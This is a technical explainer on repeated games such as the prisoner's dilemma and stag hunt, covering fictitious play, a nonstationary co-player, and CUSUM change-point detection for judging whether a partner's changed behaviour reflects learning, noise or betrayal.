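# When a Learning Agent's Changes Are Mistaken for Betrayal

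## How learning by one player can look like betrayal to another

Firms that set prices against each other, states that keep or break agreements, and software agents that share a task all deal with the same others repeatedly. How well each does depends on what the others do next, so each has to predict them. Game theorists, who study such situations mathematically, call them repeated games. The easiest way to predict another player is to assume that it follows a fixed rule, estimate the rule from its past moves, and act on the estimate.

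An agent that assumes the other player doesn't learn can mistake learning for betrayal. A learner experiments and corrects its mistakes, so its behavior changes over time. The agent has to explain that change some other way, and when both sides depend on mutual restraint, the most obvious explanation is that the other player has stopped cooperating. The agent may then retaliate against a player that was only experimenting. Sometimes the suspicion is right, because the other player has learned to take advantage of the agent.

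### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such a relationship is the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story, a prosecutor puts two robbery suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

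Without the story, each player either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs are points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In each round, a player scores 5 points for defecting alone (T), 3 for joint cooperation (R), 1 for joint defection (P) and 0 for cooperating alone (S). *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls these the "conventional" values. Many others would work, provided they meet the conditions given in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025): T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition stops players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5 points a round, against 3 for steady cooperation.

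A player who cares only about points has no reason to cooperate if the game is played once. In a repeated game, that player can have a reason to cooperate, because the other player can respond to each move in later rounds. The best-known strategy for responding is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while a player who always cooperates gets 30.

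Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two contests between computer programs. Axelrod ran the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), with entries mainly from game theorists, and a larger contest followed. The victories are weaker evidence of its general merit than people once thought. When Knight and colleagues ran the second contest 25,000 times with the original programs, tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. When Rapoport and colleagues rearranged the first contest into group stages and a final, it won only 11% of the possible draws. It remains a useful benchmark because everyone can see exactly what it does.

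### Why another player's learning unsettles an agent's surroundings

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A stationary policy does not change over time, though it may react to what others do. As Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, tit-for-tat is stationary because its next move depends on past moves and never on the round number. So a stationary co-player (any other agent in the same interaction, partner or rival) need not be simple. An agent that assumes its co-player is stationary can cope with one that retaliates, but not with one whose rule for retaliating changes between round 5 and round 500.

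A learner is an agent whose policy changes with experience, according to some learning rule. Agents commonly keep an opponent model, an internal estimate of how a co-player will act. The term covers friendly partners too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines this model as a function that takes the history of play and returns an estimate of the other agents' policies. The paper notes that this estimate is hard to make when a co-player is learning, because the history mixes actions from its current policy with actions from earlier policies it no longer follows.

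They write the consequence as an inequality:

$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_k) \neq J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_{k+1})$$

Here $J^i$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect, with later rewards counting for less, $\pi^i$ is its own policy, and $\pi^{-i}_k$ stands for the policies of all the other agents after $k$ learning updates. One more update by the others can change what agent $i$ earns even though the game and agent $i$'s own policy stay the same. For example, an agent that always cooperates earns an average of 2.85 points a round against a co-player that cooperates in 95% of rounds. If learning lowers the co-player's cooperation rate to 50%, the agent's average falls to 1.5 points under the same payoff table.

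An agent's environment is nonstationary when its behaviour changes over time. These changes affect both the agent's rewards and what it should do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where playing paper is right against a player that always plays rock but stops being right as that player's policy changes. The article also notes that the effect grows stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

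Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error. Its estimates are proven to converge to the true values if it tries every action in every state often enough and its environment doesn't change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues stress that this guarantee no longer holds when another player is also learning, though it still holds when the other player randomises without learning.

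### How designers had responded by 2017

The same survey sorted the methods then in use into five groups by how they deal with a changing co-player. Its list of algorithms is out of date, but the groups are still a good guide to what an agent can and cannot notice.

Some learning methods ignore the possibility that a co-player will change its policy. Q-learning does this if a designer applies it to a game unaltered, and so does fictitious play, which assumes that the co-player's policy matches the frequencies of its past moves. The survey's example is a co-player that defects at random in three rounds out of four. Defection earns 2 points a round against it and cooperation earns 0.75, so the agent learns to defect. The co-player then switches to tit-for-tat. Steady defection now earns 1 point a round while steady cooperation would earn 3, so defecting is now the wrong strategy. The agent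 loses points by missing the co-player's improvement, just as it would by falsely suspecting betrayal.

Other methods forget old observations as new ones arrive, which suits gradual change. The survey's example, an extension of Q-learning with a variable learning rate, aims to converge when both players use it, but that guarantee doesn't hold if the co-player uses something else. Methods that respond to target opponents start from a list of strategies the co-player might use. If a designer knows that the co-player switches at random between tit-for-tat and a few other named strategies, they can prepare a response to each, and the agent only has to work out which one it is facing. The agent has no prepared response to a strategy that isn't on the list.

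An agent can also build its own list of models during play, assuming that the co-player keeps to one fixed strategy for a long stretch and then moves to another. It can recognise an old strategy when the co-player returns to it. In the most elaborate group of methods, theory of mind, the agent assumes that the co-player is reasoning about the agent too. If the co-player picks its best response to what it expects the agent to do, the agent picks its best response to that, and so on for as many levels as computing power allows.

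This scheme accounts for less learning than its labels suggest. Model-learning agents treat change as a switch between fixed strategies, so they interpret a co-player that improves a little every round as a long series of different players. Most of the theory-of-mind methods in the survey's table assume that the co-player doesn't adapt at all. They model it as reasoning, sometimes several levels deep, but in a fixed way.

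Designers have since developed more methods. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions learning rules that run at several speeds at once, and schemes for adapting quickly when a teammate's policy changes without warning. These help an agent keep up with a change, but identifying its cause is a separate problem.

### Noise, drift and deliberate switches

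A co-player's behaviour can change for different reasons. Exploration noise consists of actions a learner takes to gather information rather than because it currently rates them best. Learning drift is gradual change in a policy as its learning rule responds to experience. A strategic switch is a deliberate move from one policy to another for advantage. Betrayal, in the sense that matters for retaliation, is a change made to gain by making the other player worse off.

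Unlike the other causes, exploration noise need not involve any change of policy. A learner that explores at a constant rate and has otherwise settled is following a stationary policy with some randomness, so its partner sees varying moves from the same policy. Designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on, so the noise decreases over time.

However, noise can contribute to drift. Consider a version of Q-learning that uses only the immediate payoff and moves its estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards each new result. Suppose its estimates are 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and its partner always cooperates. Each exploratory defection earns 5 points, so after seven of them the estimate for defection has risen to about 3.1, and defection becomes the learner's preferred move. The estimate rose gradually over hundreds of rounds, but a learner that always takes the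 higher-rated action changes its behaviour abruptly, which looks exactly like a switch to its partner.

Not every deliberate switch is a betrayal. When a player chooses to replace constant defection with tit-for-tat, for example, both sides gain. Drift, on the other hand, can lead to steady exploitation that nobody planned. Deciding whether a rule that only follows its own payoffs can betray anyone is harder than the definition makes it look.

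*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim about this confusion, that exploratory defections are "statistically indistinguishable from hostile policy shifts". It uses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters share a large prize if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after a hare gets a smaller prize for certain, and a lone stag hunter gets the least. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to join in, which means at least 75% of the time if the prizes are 4, 3 and 0. An agent close to that threshold can switch to hunting hares because, according to the paper, it takes its partner's exploration as a sign of long-run intent.

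A single defection doesn't show why a player defected, but a longer record helps. A partner that defects in one round out of forty will soon have a very different record from one that has turned hostile for good. Whether greed is a good explanation also depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a hunter who deserts a willing partner gets less than they would have from hunting together, so greed is a poor explanation. Greed does explain defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects against a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3.

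### Forty rounds with an exploring partner

Suppose that a learner has settled on cooperation but picks a random action in 5% of rounds, with cooperation and defection equally likely. It then defects by exploration in 2.5% of all rounds. The chance of at least one defection within 40 rounds is $1 - 0.975^{40}$, or about 64%, and within 120 rounds it is about 95%. When the learner defects, its partner receives 0 instead of the 3 it expected, and the learner receives 5.

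How the partner interprets this depends on which fixed strategies it considers possible. Suppose it considers only two, a loyal player who defects by accident once in a thousand rounds and a cheat who defects once in twenty rounds to get the 5 points. The partner starts with a 10% probability that the learner is a cheat and updates it using Bayes' rule. After 39 cooperative rounds, the probability falls to about 1.5%. In round 40 the learner explores by defecting. Because a cheat is fifty times as likely as a loyal player to defect in any given round, the probability jumps to about 44%. If the learner makes one more exploratory defection by round 80, it reaches about 85%.

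The starting figures are arbitrary, but the calculation is correct. The problem is that the list of possible types doesn't include a learner. Both types on the list are fixed, so the partner must treat each defection as evidence of the other player's permanent type and use it to predict every later round. If the learner is about to stop exploring, that prediction is badly wrong.

A partner that only counts defections would do better at first. One defection in forty rounds gives an estimate of 2.5%, which is the learner's true rate, and the expected loss is only 0.075 points a round. Assuming a fixed strategy is harmless here until the learner's policy changes. The harm comes from what the partner infers from the count and how severely it retaliates. A partner with a trigger strategy, which cooperates until it sees a deviation and then punishes, would retaliate after a single defection without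 first reaching an 85% suspicion.

Even if the partner considered that the other player might be learning, it could not tell from the number of defections alone, because a fixed policy that defects at random in 2.5% of rounds produces the same record as the exploring learner. The partner would need further evidence, such as what the other player does next.

Theory can establish what follows from given assumptions, and simulation shows how particular algorithms behave when the experimenter controls every rule of the game. Controlled experiments test whether people and language models actually mistake learning for betrayal. Observation of markets, deployed AI services and states covers cases with real stakes, but observers can seldom see why behaviour changed.

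## Fictitious play and the assumption of a fixed opponent

The simplest learning method that treats the other player as fixed is fictitious play. George Brown proposed it in 1951 as a procedure for finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists later reinterpreted it as a model of how people with limited reasoning ability learn, as Sparrow, van Strien and Harris recount in *Fictitious Play in 3 × 3 Games* (2018).

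Qu, Smyrnakis and Veres (2018), in *SMCL*, break the method into three steps, which a player repeats every round. It observes what the other player did, updates its estimate of that player's strategy, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff against the estimate. The estimate is just a count. In the notation that Smyrnakis and Leslie use in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011), it is

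$$\kappa_t(s) = \kappa_{t-1}(s) + I_t(s), \qquad \sigma_t(s) = \frac{\kappa_t(s)}{\sum_{s'} \kappa_t(s')}$$

where $\kappa_t(s)$ is the count for action $s$ after round $t$, $I_t(s)$ is 1 if the other player chose $s$ in that round and 0 if not, and $\sigma_t(s)$ is the estimated probability of $s$. A player can start with some counts already in place to represent its prior opinion.

In the stag hunt with prizes of 4, 3 and 0, the threshold for hunting the stag is 75%. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each action and sees its partner hunt the stag in six of the first eight rounds. It estimates a 7/10, or 70%, chance that its partner will hunt the stag next, so it hunts hares. If the partner hunts the stag in each of the next three rounds, the estimate rises to 10/13, or 77%, and the agent hunts the stag too.

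With no starting counts, the same rule can be written as a running correction:

$$\sigma_t(s) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(s) + \frac{1}{t}\, I_t(s)$$

After round 10, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest action, and after round 1,000 it moves a thousandth of the way. This is sensible if the other player draws every action from the same probabilities, but Smyrnakis and Leslie point out that the estimate adapts poorly if the other player changes strategy.

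This assumption is stricter than stationarity, because tit-for-tat is stationary but can't be described by a single probability of cooperating. Fictitious play also maximizes only the current round's payoff, so in the prisoner's dilemma it defects regardless of the opponent's past moves. Its estimate of the opponent affects its behaviour only in games like the stag hunt, where the best action depends on what the other player is likely to do.

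### Where the averages settle

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved the main result in favour of fictitious play. If both players use it in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of their actions converge to the set of Nash equilibria, whatever they believed at the start and however they break ties. Later proofs cover almost all games in which one player has only two actions, and potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its action.

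These results are about how often each move is played, and the sequence of moves can look nothing like equilibrium play. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. Suppose both use fictitious play, start with no counts and show heads when tied. The player who wants a mismatch then shows one head, five tails, nine heads, thirteen tails, and so on, with each run four longer than the last. The overall share of heads approaches one half. But in the middle of a long run, anyone looking at the last few rounds could predict the next move, while a player that counts every round since the start still treats the opponent as a slightly biased coin.

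Qu and colleagues show how badly this can turn out for partners. In their game, both players earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 if they don't. Player 1 starts out slightly more confident that its partner will choose the first option (0.511 against 0.489), and player 2 has the opposite leaning. In the most likely opening, player 1 picks the first option and player 2 the second. Each then has more evidence for the option its partner just chose, so both switch and miss each other again, and the cycle continues. Their estimates approach 50%, which is an equilibrium of the game, but they earn nothing in any round. If they had randomised, they would have earned half a point a round on average. Either player could escape by noticing that the other alternates, but both only count their partner's past choices and don't track the order.

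Even in zero-sum games the frequencies need not settle on one value. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column and pays the amount shown:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

As long as the row player has chosen Top between a quarter and three quarters of the time, Right is the column player's best reply. Every frequency in that range is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. But when the column player chooses Right, the row player gets the same payoff from either row, so the row player has no reason to switch and keeps choosing the same one. When the share of Top goes above three quarters, Middle becomes the column player's best reply, and after a few rounds of Middle, the row player switches to Bottom. The share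 of Top then falls to a quarter before it starts to rise again. Each swing takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it, so one that starts at round 1,000 ends near round 3,000.

Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can stop this when four conditions hold. First, neither player has a strictly dominated action (one that some other choice beats whatever the opponent does). Second, one player's equilibrium strategies form a set of positive measure, which in this example means a range rather than isolated points. Third, each of those strategies uses all of that player's actions. Fourth, that player's initial frequencies lie outside the set, as they do if it starts with no counts. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never produce such a range, though round-number payoffs can. Someone who watched the row player for 500 rounds in the middle of a swing would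 see it choose the same row every time and might take the next swing for a deliberate change of policy, even though the row player follows the same rule throughout.

### Shapley's three-by-three game

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge even to the set of equilibria. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964. Players A and B each choose 1, 2 or 3. A earns a point for choosing the same number as B. B earns a point for choosing the number after A's, with 1 coming after 3. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each number with probability 1/3.

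Suppose that A has mostly been choosing 1. B's best response is 2, so B plays 2 and earns the point every round. Once 2 becomes B's most frequent choice, A switches to 2 and starts matching B. B keeps playing 2 until A has chosen 2 more often than 1, and then moves to 3. A follows to 3, B moves to 1, A follows to 1, and B moves to 2 again. The pairs of choices, with A's first, run (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1), (1,1) and then repeat.

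The cycle never dies out because the counts keep growing. A player with 10,000 rounds on record needs thousands of new observations to change its mind. Sparrow and colleagues calculated the duration of each step in a continuous-time version of the game, and their figures imply that each step increases the total number of rounds played by nearly half. A full cycle therefore multiplies the total by about ten. One of the players scores in every round, so together they earn 1 point a round, more than the 2/3 they would earn in equilibrium. But each player's model of the other is wrong throughout, because it describes a random mixture while the other player repeats one number for long stretches.

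The pattern also depends on the exact payoffs. When Sparrow and colleagues varied a single number in the payoff tables, play became erratic over part of the range instead of cycling regularly, even though neither player was exploring or choosing at random.

### How an adaptive opponent exploits a counter

A player in Shapley's game loses points because its partner happens to be changing its strategy. An opponent that understands fictitious play can do much more damage. In matching pennies, suppose the counting player wins by matching. Its opponent counts its own past moves, works out which side the counting player will show next, and shows the other side. If the opponent also knows how the counting player breaks ties, it wins every round.

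The standard measure of such a loss is regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the same moves and what the player earned. The opponent here ends up alternating between heads and tails, so always showing heads would have broken even to within a point. The counting player's regret is therefore about 1 point a round for as long as the game lasts. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, the opponent can be sure of winning only every second round, and the regret falls to half a point a round. This is the reverse of mistaking learning for betrayal, because the player is being exploited and sees nothing suspicious. It only counts the opponent's moves, and the counts are about half heads and half tails, as they would be for a fair coin.

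Randomness can protect the counting player, but only if the opponent can't work out the random choices. Li and Tewari (2017), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, studied a player that tosses a coin for each past round and best-responds only to the rounds that come up heads. If the player tosses again for every past round before each move, its average regret goes to zero against any opponent. In the single-stream version, the player tosses only once for each round, and the result permanently decides whether that round counts. This version works against an opponent whose moves are fixed in advance, but against an adaptive opponent the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

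Their proof uses a different game from matching pennies. In odd rounds both of the player's actions score 0, so including those rounds in the sample makes no difference, and the player repeats its odd-round choice in the following even round. The opponent has just seen that choice, so in the even round it gives 0 points for the repeated action and almost 1 for the other. Over $T$ rounds the player can expect at most 2 points in total, while the better of the two actions would have scored at least $0.225T$. The expected regret is therefore at least $0.225T - 2$, or 223 points after 1,000 rounds.

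Two players who both use fictitious play do each other much less harm. Robinson's proof implies that in a zero-sum game with $n$ actions each, their combined regret grows no faster than $T^{1-1/(2n-2)}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ for three actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was $\sqrt{T}$ in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on breaking ties in the most damaging way.

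*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the $\sqrt{T}$ bound under any tie-breaking rule for a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors. In these games, play eventually goes through the actions in a fixed order. Regret rises only when the players change action, and the more regret has built up, the longer they wait before the next change. Reaching the $K$th change therefore takes around $K^2$ rounds, while regret grows only in proportion to $K$. However, the proof requires both players to start from the same strategy, which makes their moves identical throughout the game, so the bound isn't guaranteed against an opponent that plays differently.

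### Forgetting old rounds

The obvious repair is to give recent rounds more weight. Geometric fictitious play does this by replacing the shrinking weight $1/t$ with a constant $z$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma_t(s) = (1 - z)\,\sigma_{t-1}(s) + z\, I_t(s)$$

With $z = 0.1$, each round multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by 0.9. Suppose a partner has cooperated for 100 rounds and then starts defecting. The table shows the agent's estimate of the probability that the partner will cooperate next.

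| Consecutive defections | Plain counting | Discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 93% | 48% |
| 100 | 50% | almost 0% |

The estimate halves after 100 defections with plain counting and after 7 with the discounted version. In the stag hunt with a 75% threshold, the plain-counting agent would keep hunting stags until its partner had defected 34 times in a row, and the discounting agent would stop after 3.

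The drawback of the faster response is that a single exploratory defection lowers the estimate by a tenth. In the 75% stag hunt this does no harm, because the estimate recovers as the partner goes back to cooperating. But suppose the hare is worth 3.68 instead of 3, which raises the threshold to 92%. After one exploratory defection, the agent would hunt hares for three rounds, even if its partner immediately went back to hunting the stag every round. If the partner uses the same discounted rule, it sees the agent hunting hares and switches to hares as well. Both estimates then keep falling, and neither player hunts the stag again unless one of them experiments. With plain counting, the same defection after 100 cooperative rounds would have lowered the estimate only to 99%, and the agent would have kept hunting the stag.

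The best discount depends on how quickly the other player changes, and as Qu and colleagues note, the agent has to know that in advance. Smyrnakis and Leslie's method adjusts the discount during play. They multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$, which can change every round:

$$\kappa_t(s) = \lambda_{t-1}\,\kappa_{t-1}(s) + I_t(s), \qquad n_t = \lambda_{t-1}\, n_{t-1} + 1, \qquad \sigma_t(s) = \frac{\kappa_t(s)}{n_t}$$

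A factor of 1 gives plain counting, and a factor of 0 makes the agent respond only to the last action. After the other player chooses $s_t$, the agent updates the factor:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda} \ln \sigma_{t-1}(s_t)$$

The derivative indicates whether a slightly longer memory would have made the latest action less surprising. The factor rises if so, and falls if a shorter memory would have predicted the action better. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of the step.

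After a long cooperative record, this rule treats an isolated defection differently from a run of them. If the partner defects twice in a row, a shorter memory would have predicted the second defection better, so the agent forgets faster. If the partner defects once and then cooperates, a longer memory would have predicted the return to cooperation better, so the agent forgets more slowly. An agent with an exploring partner needs roughly this distinction, but the rule can't make it until at least one round after the first defection.

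Smyrnakis and Leslie tested the method on a simple coordination problem, a task of assigning vehicles to targets, and a disaster-management simulation. It converged at least as fast as the geometric and randomised versions of fictitious play. They designed the method for groups of agents working towards a common objective, so these results provide little evidence about how it performs against opponents who try to exploit it. They also warn that a badly chosen starting factor or learning rate can lead to poor results. For abrupt changes, they cite earlier work that found it best to detect the jump and restart the estimate, which requires a formal test for jumps.

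### Limits on any better model

A cleverer agent could model its co-player as a learner and reason about all future rounds, not just the next one. Two impossibility results limit what this can achieve when both players do it.

John Nachbar studied two players in an infinitely repeated game who value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each starts with a belief about the other's whole strategy, meaning its plan for every possible history, and plays the best response to that belief. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that if such players learn to predict the course of play, it comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that cautious beliefs, which give weight to many strategies, are not enough to guarantee this learning, because in many games they lead to a contradiction. If the players' beliefs meet a diversity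 condition that he calls neutrality, each player's best response is a strategy that the other was certain it would not use.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy learnability, consistency and a diversity condition called CS at the same time. Roughly, a player with learnable beliefs can come to predict any strategy in the set it takes seriously, and consistency requires the players' best responses to stay inside those sets. The diversity condition is needed because two players who are each certain from the start that the other will play its part of a particular equilibrium can predict each other perfectly, but only by ruling out nearly everything else.

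Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that learnability is too strong a requirement. For play to reach an equilibrium, players need only be able to learn each other's optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Partners with a strong common interest may therefore avoid a problem that rivals cannot.

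Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, consider perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs and can learn only from observed actions. They show that in some games such players cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on its prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change its behaviour in response, which makes the prediction wrong. As they put it, the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one "a positive fraction of the time", so the errors don't fade as evidence builds up.

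Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty. If both players could confidently predict each other's next move, the one who wants a mismatch would switch and make the other's prediction wrong. Both can be right only if each randomises in exactly the proportions that leave the other indifferent. A player who best-responds has no reason to use those proportions, because it chooses one side for certain unless it is indifferent, in which case all choices are equally good.

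Neither result applies to every game, and both assume that the players always choose their best response, so they don't cover an agent that settles for a good enough one. In the games they do cover, a large and repeated prediction error is not evidence of betrayal, because it can arise between two players who are only responding to each other as well as they can.

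## Detection delay and false alarms when another agent's behaviour changes

An agent that discounts old rounds adjusts its estimate after every surprise, however small. An agent can instead keep its old estimate until it has enough evidence that the estimate is out of date, and then replace it all at once. Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with how much evidence is enough.

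Change detection began in factories, as a way to notice when a machine had started turning out bad parts. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the earliest method, Shewhart's control chart, which compares each measurement separately with fixed limits. The chart is simple but slow to detect small changes. In a game where each player either cooperates or defects, such a rule must raise an alarm at every defection or at none. If it raises one at every defection, and a partner defects by accident in 5% of rounds, there will be a false alarm every 20 rounds on average. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations instead.

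### Page's running total

Suppose a partner has been cooperating in 95% of rounds, and the agent wants to know as soon as possible if the rate falls to 50%. It gives each move a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

$$Z_n = \ln \frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}$$

Here $X_n$ is the partner's move in round $n$, $f_0$ is the probability of that move under the old behaviour, and $f_1$ is its probability under the new behaviour. Cooperation scores ln(0.50/0.95) ≈ −0.64, and defection scores ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ +2.30. The average score per round is −0.49 before the change and +0.83 after it.

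Page's statistic, the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), is a running total of these scores that can't go below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The agent raises the alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. With $h$ set at 6.9, one possible sequence of moves looks like this:

| Round | Partner's move | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | −0.64 | 0 |
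| 2 | Defects | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| 3 | Cooperates | −0.64 | 1.66 |
| 4 | Cooperates | −0.64 | 1.02 |
| 5 | Defects | +2.30 | 3.32 |
| 6 | Defects | +2.30 | 5.62 |
| 7 | Cooperates | −0.64 | 4.98 |
| 8 | Defects | +2.30 | 7.28 (alarm) |

A single exploratory defection has no lasting effect here, because four cooperative rounds bring the total back to zero. Three defections in a row trigger the alarm, and so do four within seven rounds.

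The floor at zero prevents a long run of cooperation from offsetting later defections. Without it, 100 cooperative rounds would take the total down to −64, and the partner could then defect 30 times in a row before the alarm. The floor also helps date the change, because the most likely start is the round after the total was last at zero, which is round 2 in the table.

### The shortest possible delay

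Lowering the detection threshold shortens delays but produces more false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, formalised this trade-off. The user chooses the shortest acceptable average time to a false alarm, $\gamma$. Among the rules that meet this requirement, the best has the smallest average delay under the least favourable change time and preceding observations.

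The delay depends on how different the new behaviour is from the old. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(f_1 \| f_0)$, which is simply the average score per round after the change. As *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes, it is zero only if the two behaviours are identical. For CUSUM,

$$\text{mean time to a false alarm} \geq e^h, \qquad \text{average delay} \approx \frac{h}{D(f_1 \| f_0)}$$

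*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to language models that start making things up. It explains the delay as the time it takes to gather enough evidence. Each observation after the change adds $D$ units of evidence on average, and the detector must accumulate $\ln \gamma$ units before it can stop.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* how Lorden proved this. In the proof, the agent starts a new test every round. Each test adds up the scores from its own starting round with no floor, and CUSUM raises the alarm when the first of these tests reaches $h$. If the partner hasn't changed, each test has a probability of at most $e^{-h}$ of ever reaching $h$. With a threshold of 6.9, that is at most about 1 in 1,000, and Lorden showed that the first false alarm then takes at least about 1,000 rounds on average. If the partner does change,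 the test that starts at that moment needs about $h/D$ rounds to reach $h$, and CUSUM raises the alarm no later than that test does.

The harder part of the proof shows that no other rule can do better than $\ln \gamma / D$ as $\gamma$ grows large. Fifteen years later, *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed the large-$\gamma$ condition by showing that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, provided the threshold produces exactly that rate.

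The next table applies the formula to a partner that used to cooperate in 95% of rounds. The last column gives the points the agent loses to extra defections before the lower threshold triggers an alarm, assuming the agent keeps cooperating and loses 3 points per defection.

| New cooperation rate | Divergence | Delay, $h$ = 6.9 (1 false alarm per 1,000 rounds) | Delay, $h$ = 13.8 (1 per million) | Points lost |
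|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 8 rounds | 17 rounds | 11 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 21 rounds | 43 rounds | 16 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 98 rounds | 197 rounds | 29 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 334 rounds | 669 rounds | 50 |

When the change in behaviour is large, making false alarms a thousand times rarer only increases the detection delay from 8 rounds to 17. Small changes take longer to detect. At a given threshold, they also cause a larger total loss, because as the change gets smaller, the delay grows faster than the loss per round shrinks.

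These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Since $e^h$ is only a lower limit, a threshold of 6.9 gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, and far fewer when the change to be detected is small. For the fall to 85%, lowering the threshold until the rate was one per 1,000 would roughly halve the delay.

### Gradual change

All of this assumes a sudden jump from one fixed behaviour to another, but learning drift is gradual. Suppose the partner's cooperation rate falls from 95% by a tenth of a percentage point each round. If the agent uses the scores designed for a fall to 50%, the average score stays negative until the cooperation rate drops below 78%, which takes about 170 rounds. Before then, only a chance cluster of defections can set off the alarm.

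When the alarm comes, the estimated start of the change is misleading. The total will probably have been at zero well after the drift began, so the change looks recent and sudden to the agent. A partner that has been changing slowly for 200 rounds can look as if it switched 15 rounds ago.

The agent can use scores designed for a smaller change, but even a sudden small change takes a long time to detect. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's opening example, the average of a noisy measurement shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. The shift is invisible on a graph, and a good detector takes around 500 observations to find it. Continually updating the estimate of the old behaviour doesn't help either. With the discount of 0.9 from the previous section, the estimate follows about one percentage point behind the drift, so the agent never sees a large gap between old and new.

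The agent can detect a change better if it knows the path the change will take. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) deals with signals that keep changing after the change begins. For every possible starting time, its version of CUSUM compares each observation with what the signal should look like that many steps after the start. To use this on a learner, the agent would need to know the learning curve in advance, which it rarely does.

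### When the agent doesn't know the old or new behaviour

An agent usually can't know in advance how a partner will behave after a change. Lorden's generalised likelihood ratio method handles this by testing every possible starting round and every possible new cooperation rate, then using the combination that best fits the record. As false alarms become very rare, the detection delay approaches $\ln \gamma / D$ for each possible new rate, just as it would if the agent had known that rate in advance.

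At ordinary false-alarm rates, the extra freedom slows detection. When the method can choose from more explanations, a chance run of defections is more likely to fit one of them, so the threshold has to be higher. If every change worth detecting has a divergence of at least 0.07, Lorden's bound requires a threshold of about 12 instead of 6.9 to guarantee no more than one false alarm per 1,000 rounds. A fall to 50% then takes about 15 rounds to detect instead of 8. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that the bound is usually too pessimistic, so the added delay is smaller in practice. CUSUM needs only one number, while this method needs the full record of past moves, or a recent window of them in later versions.

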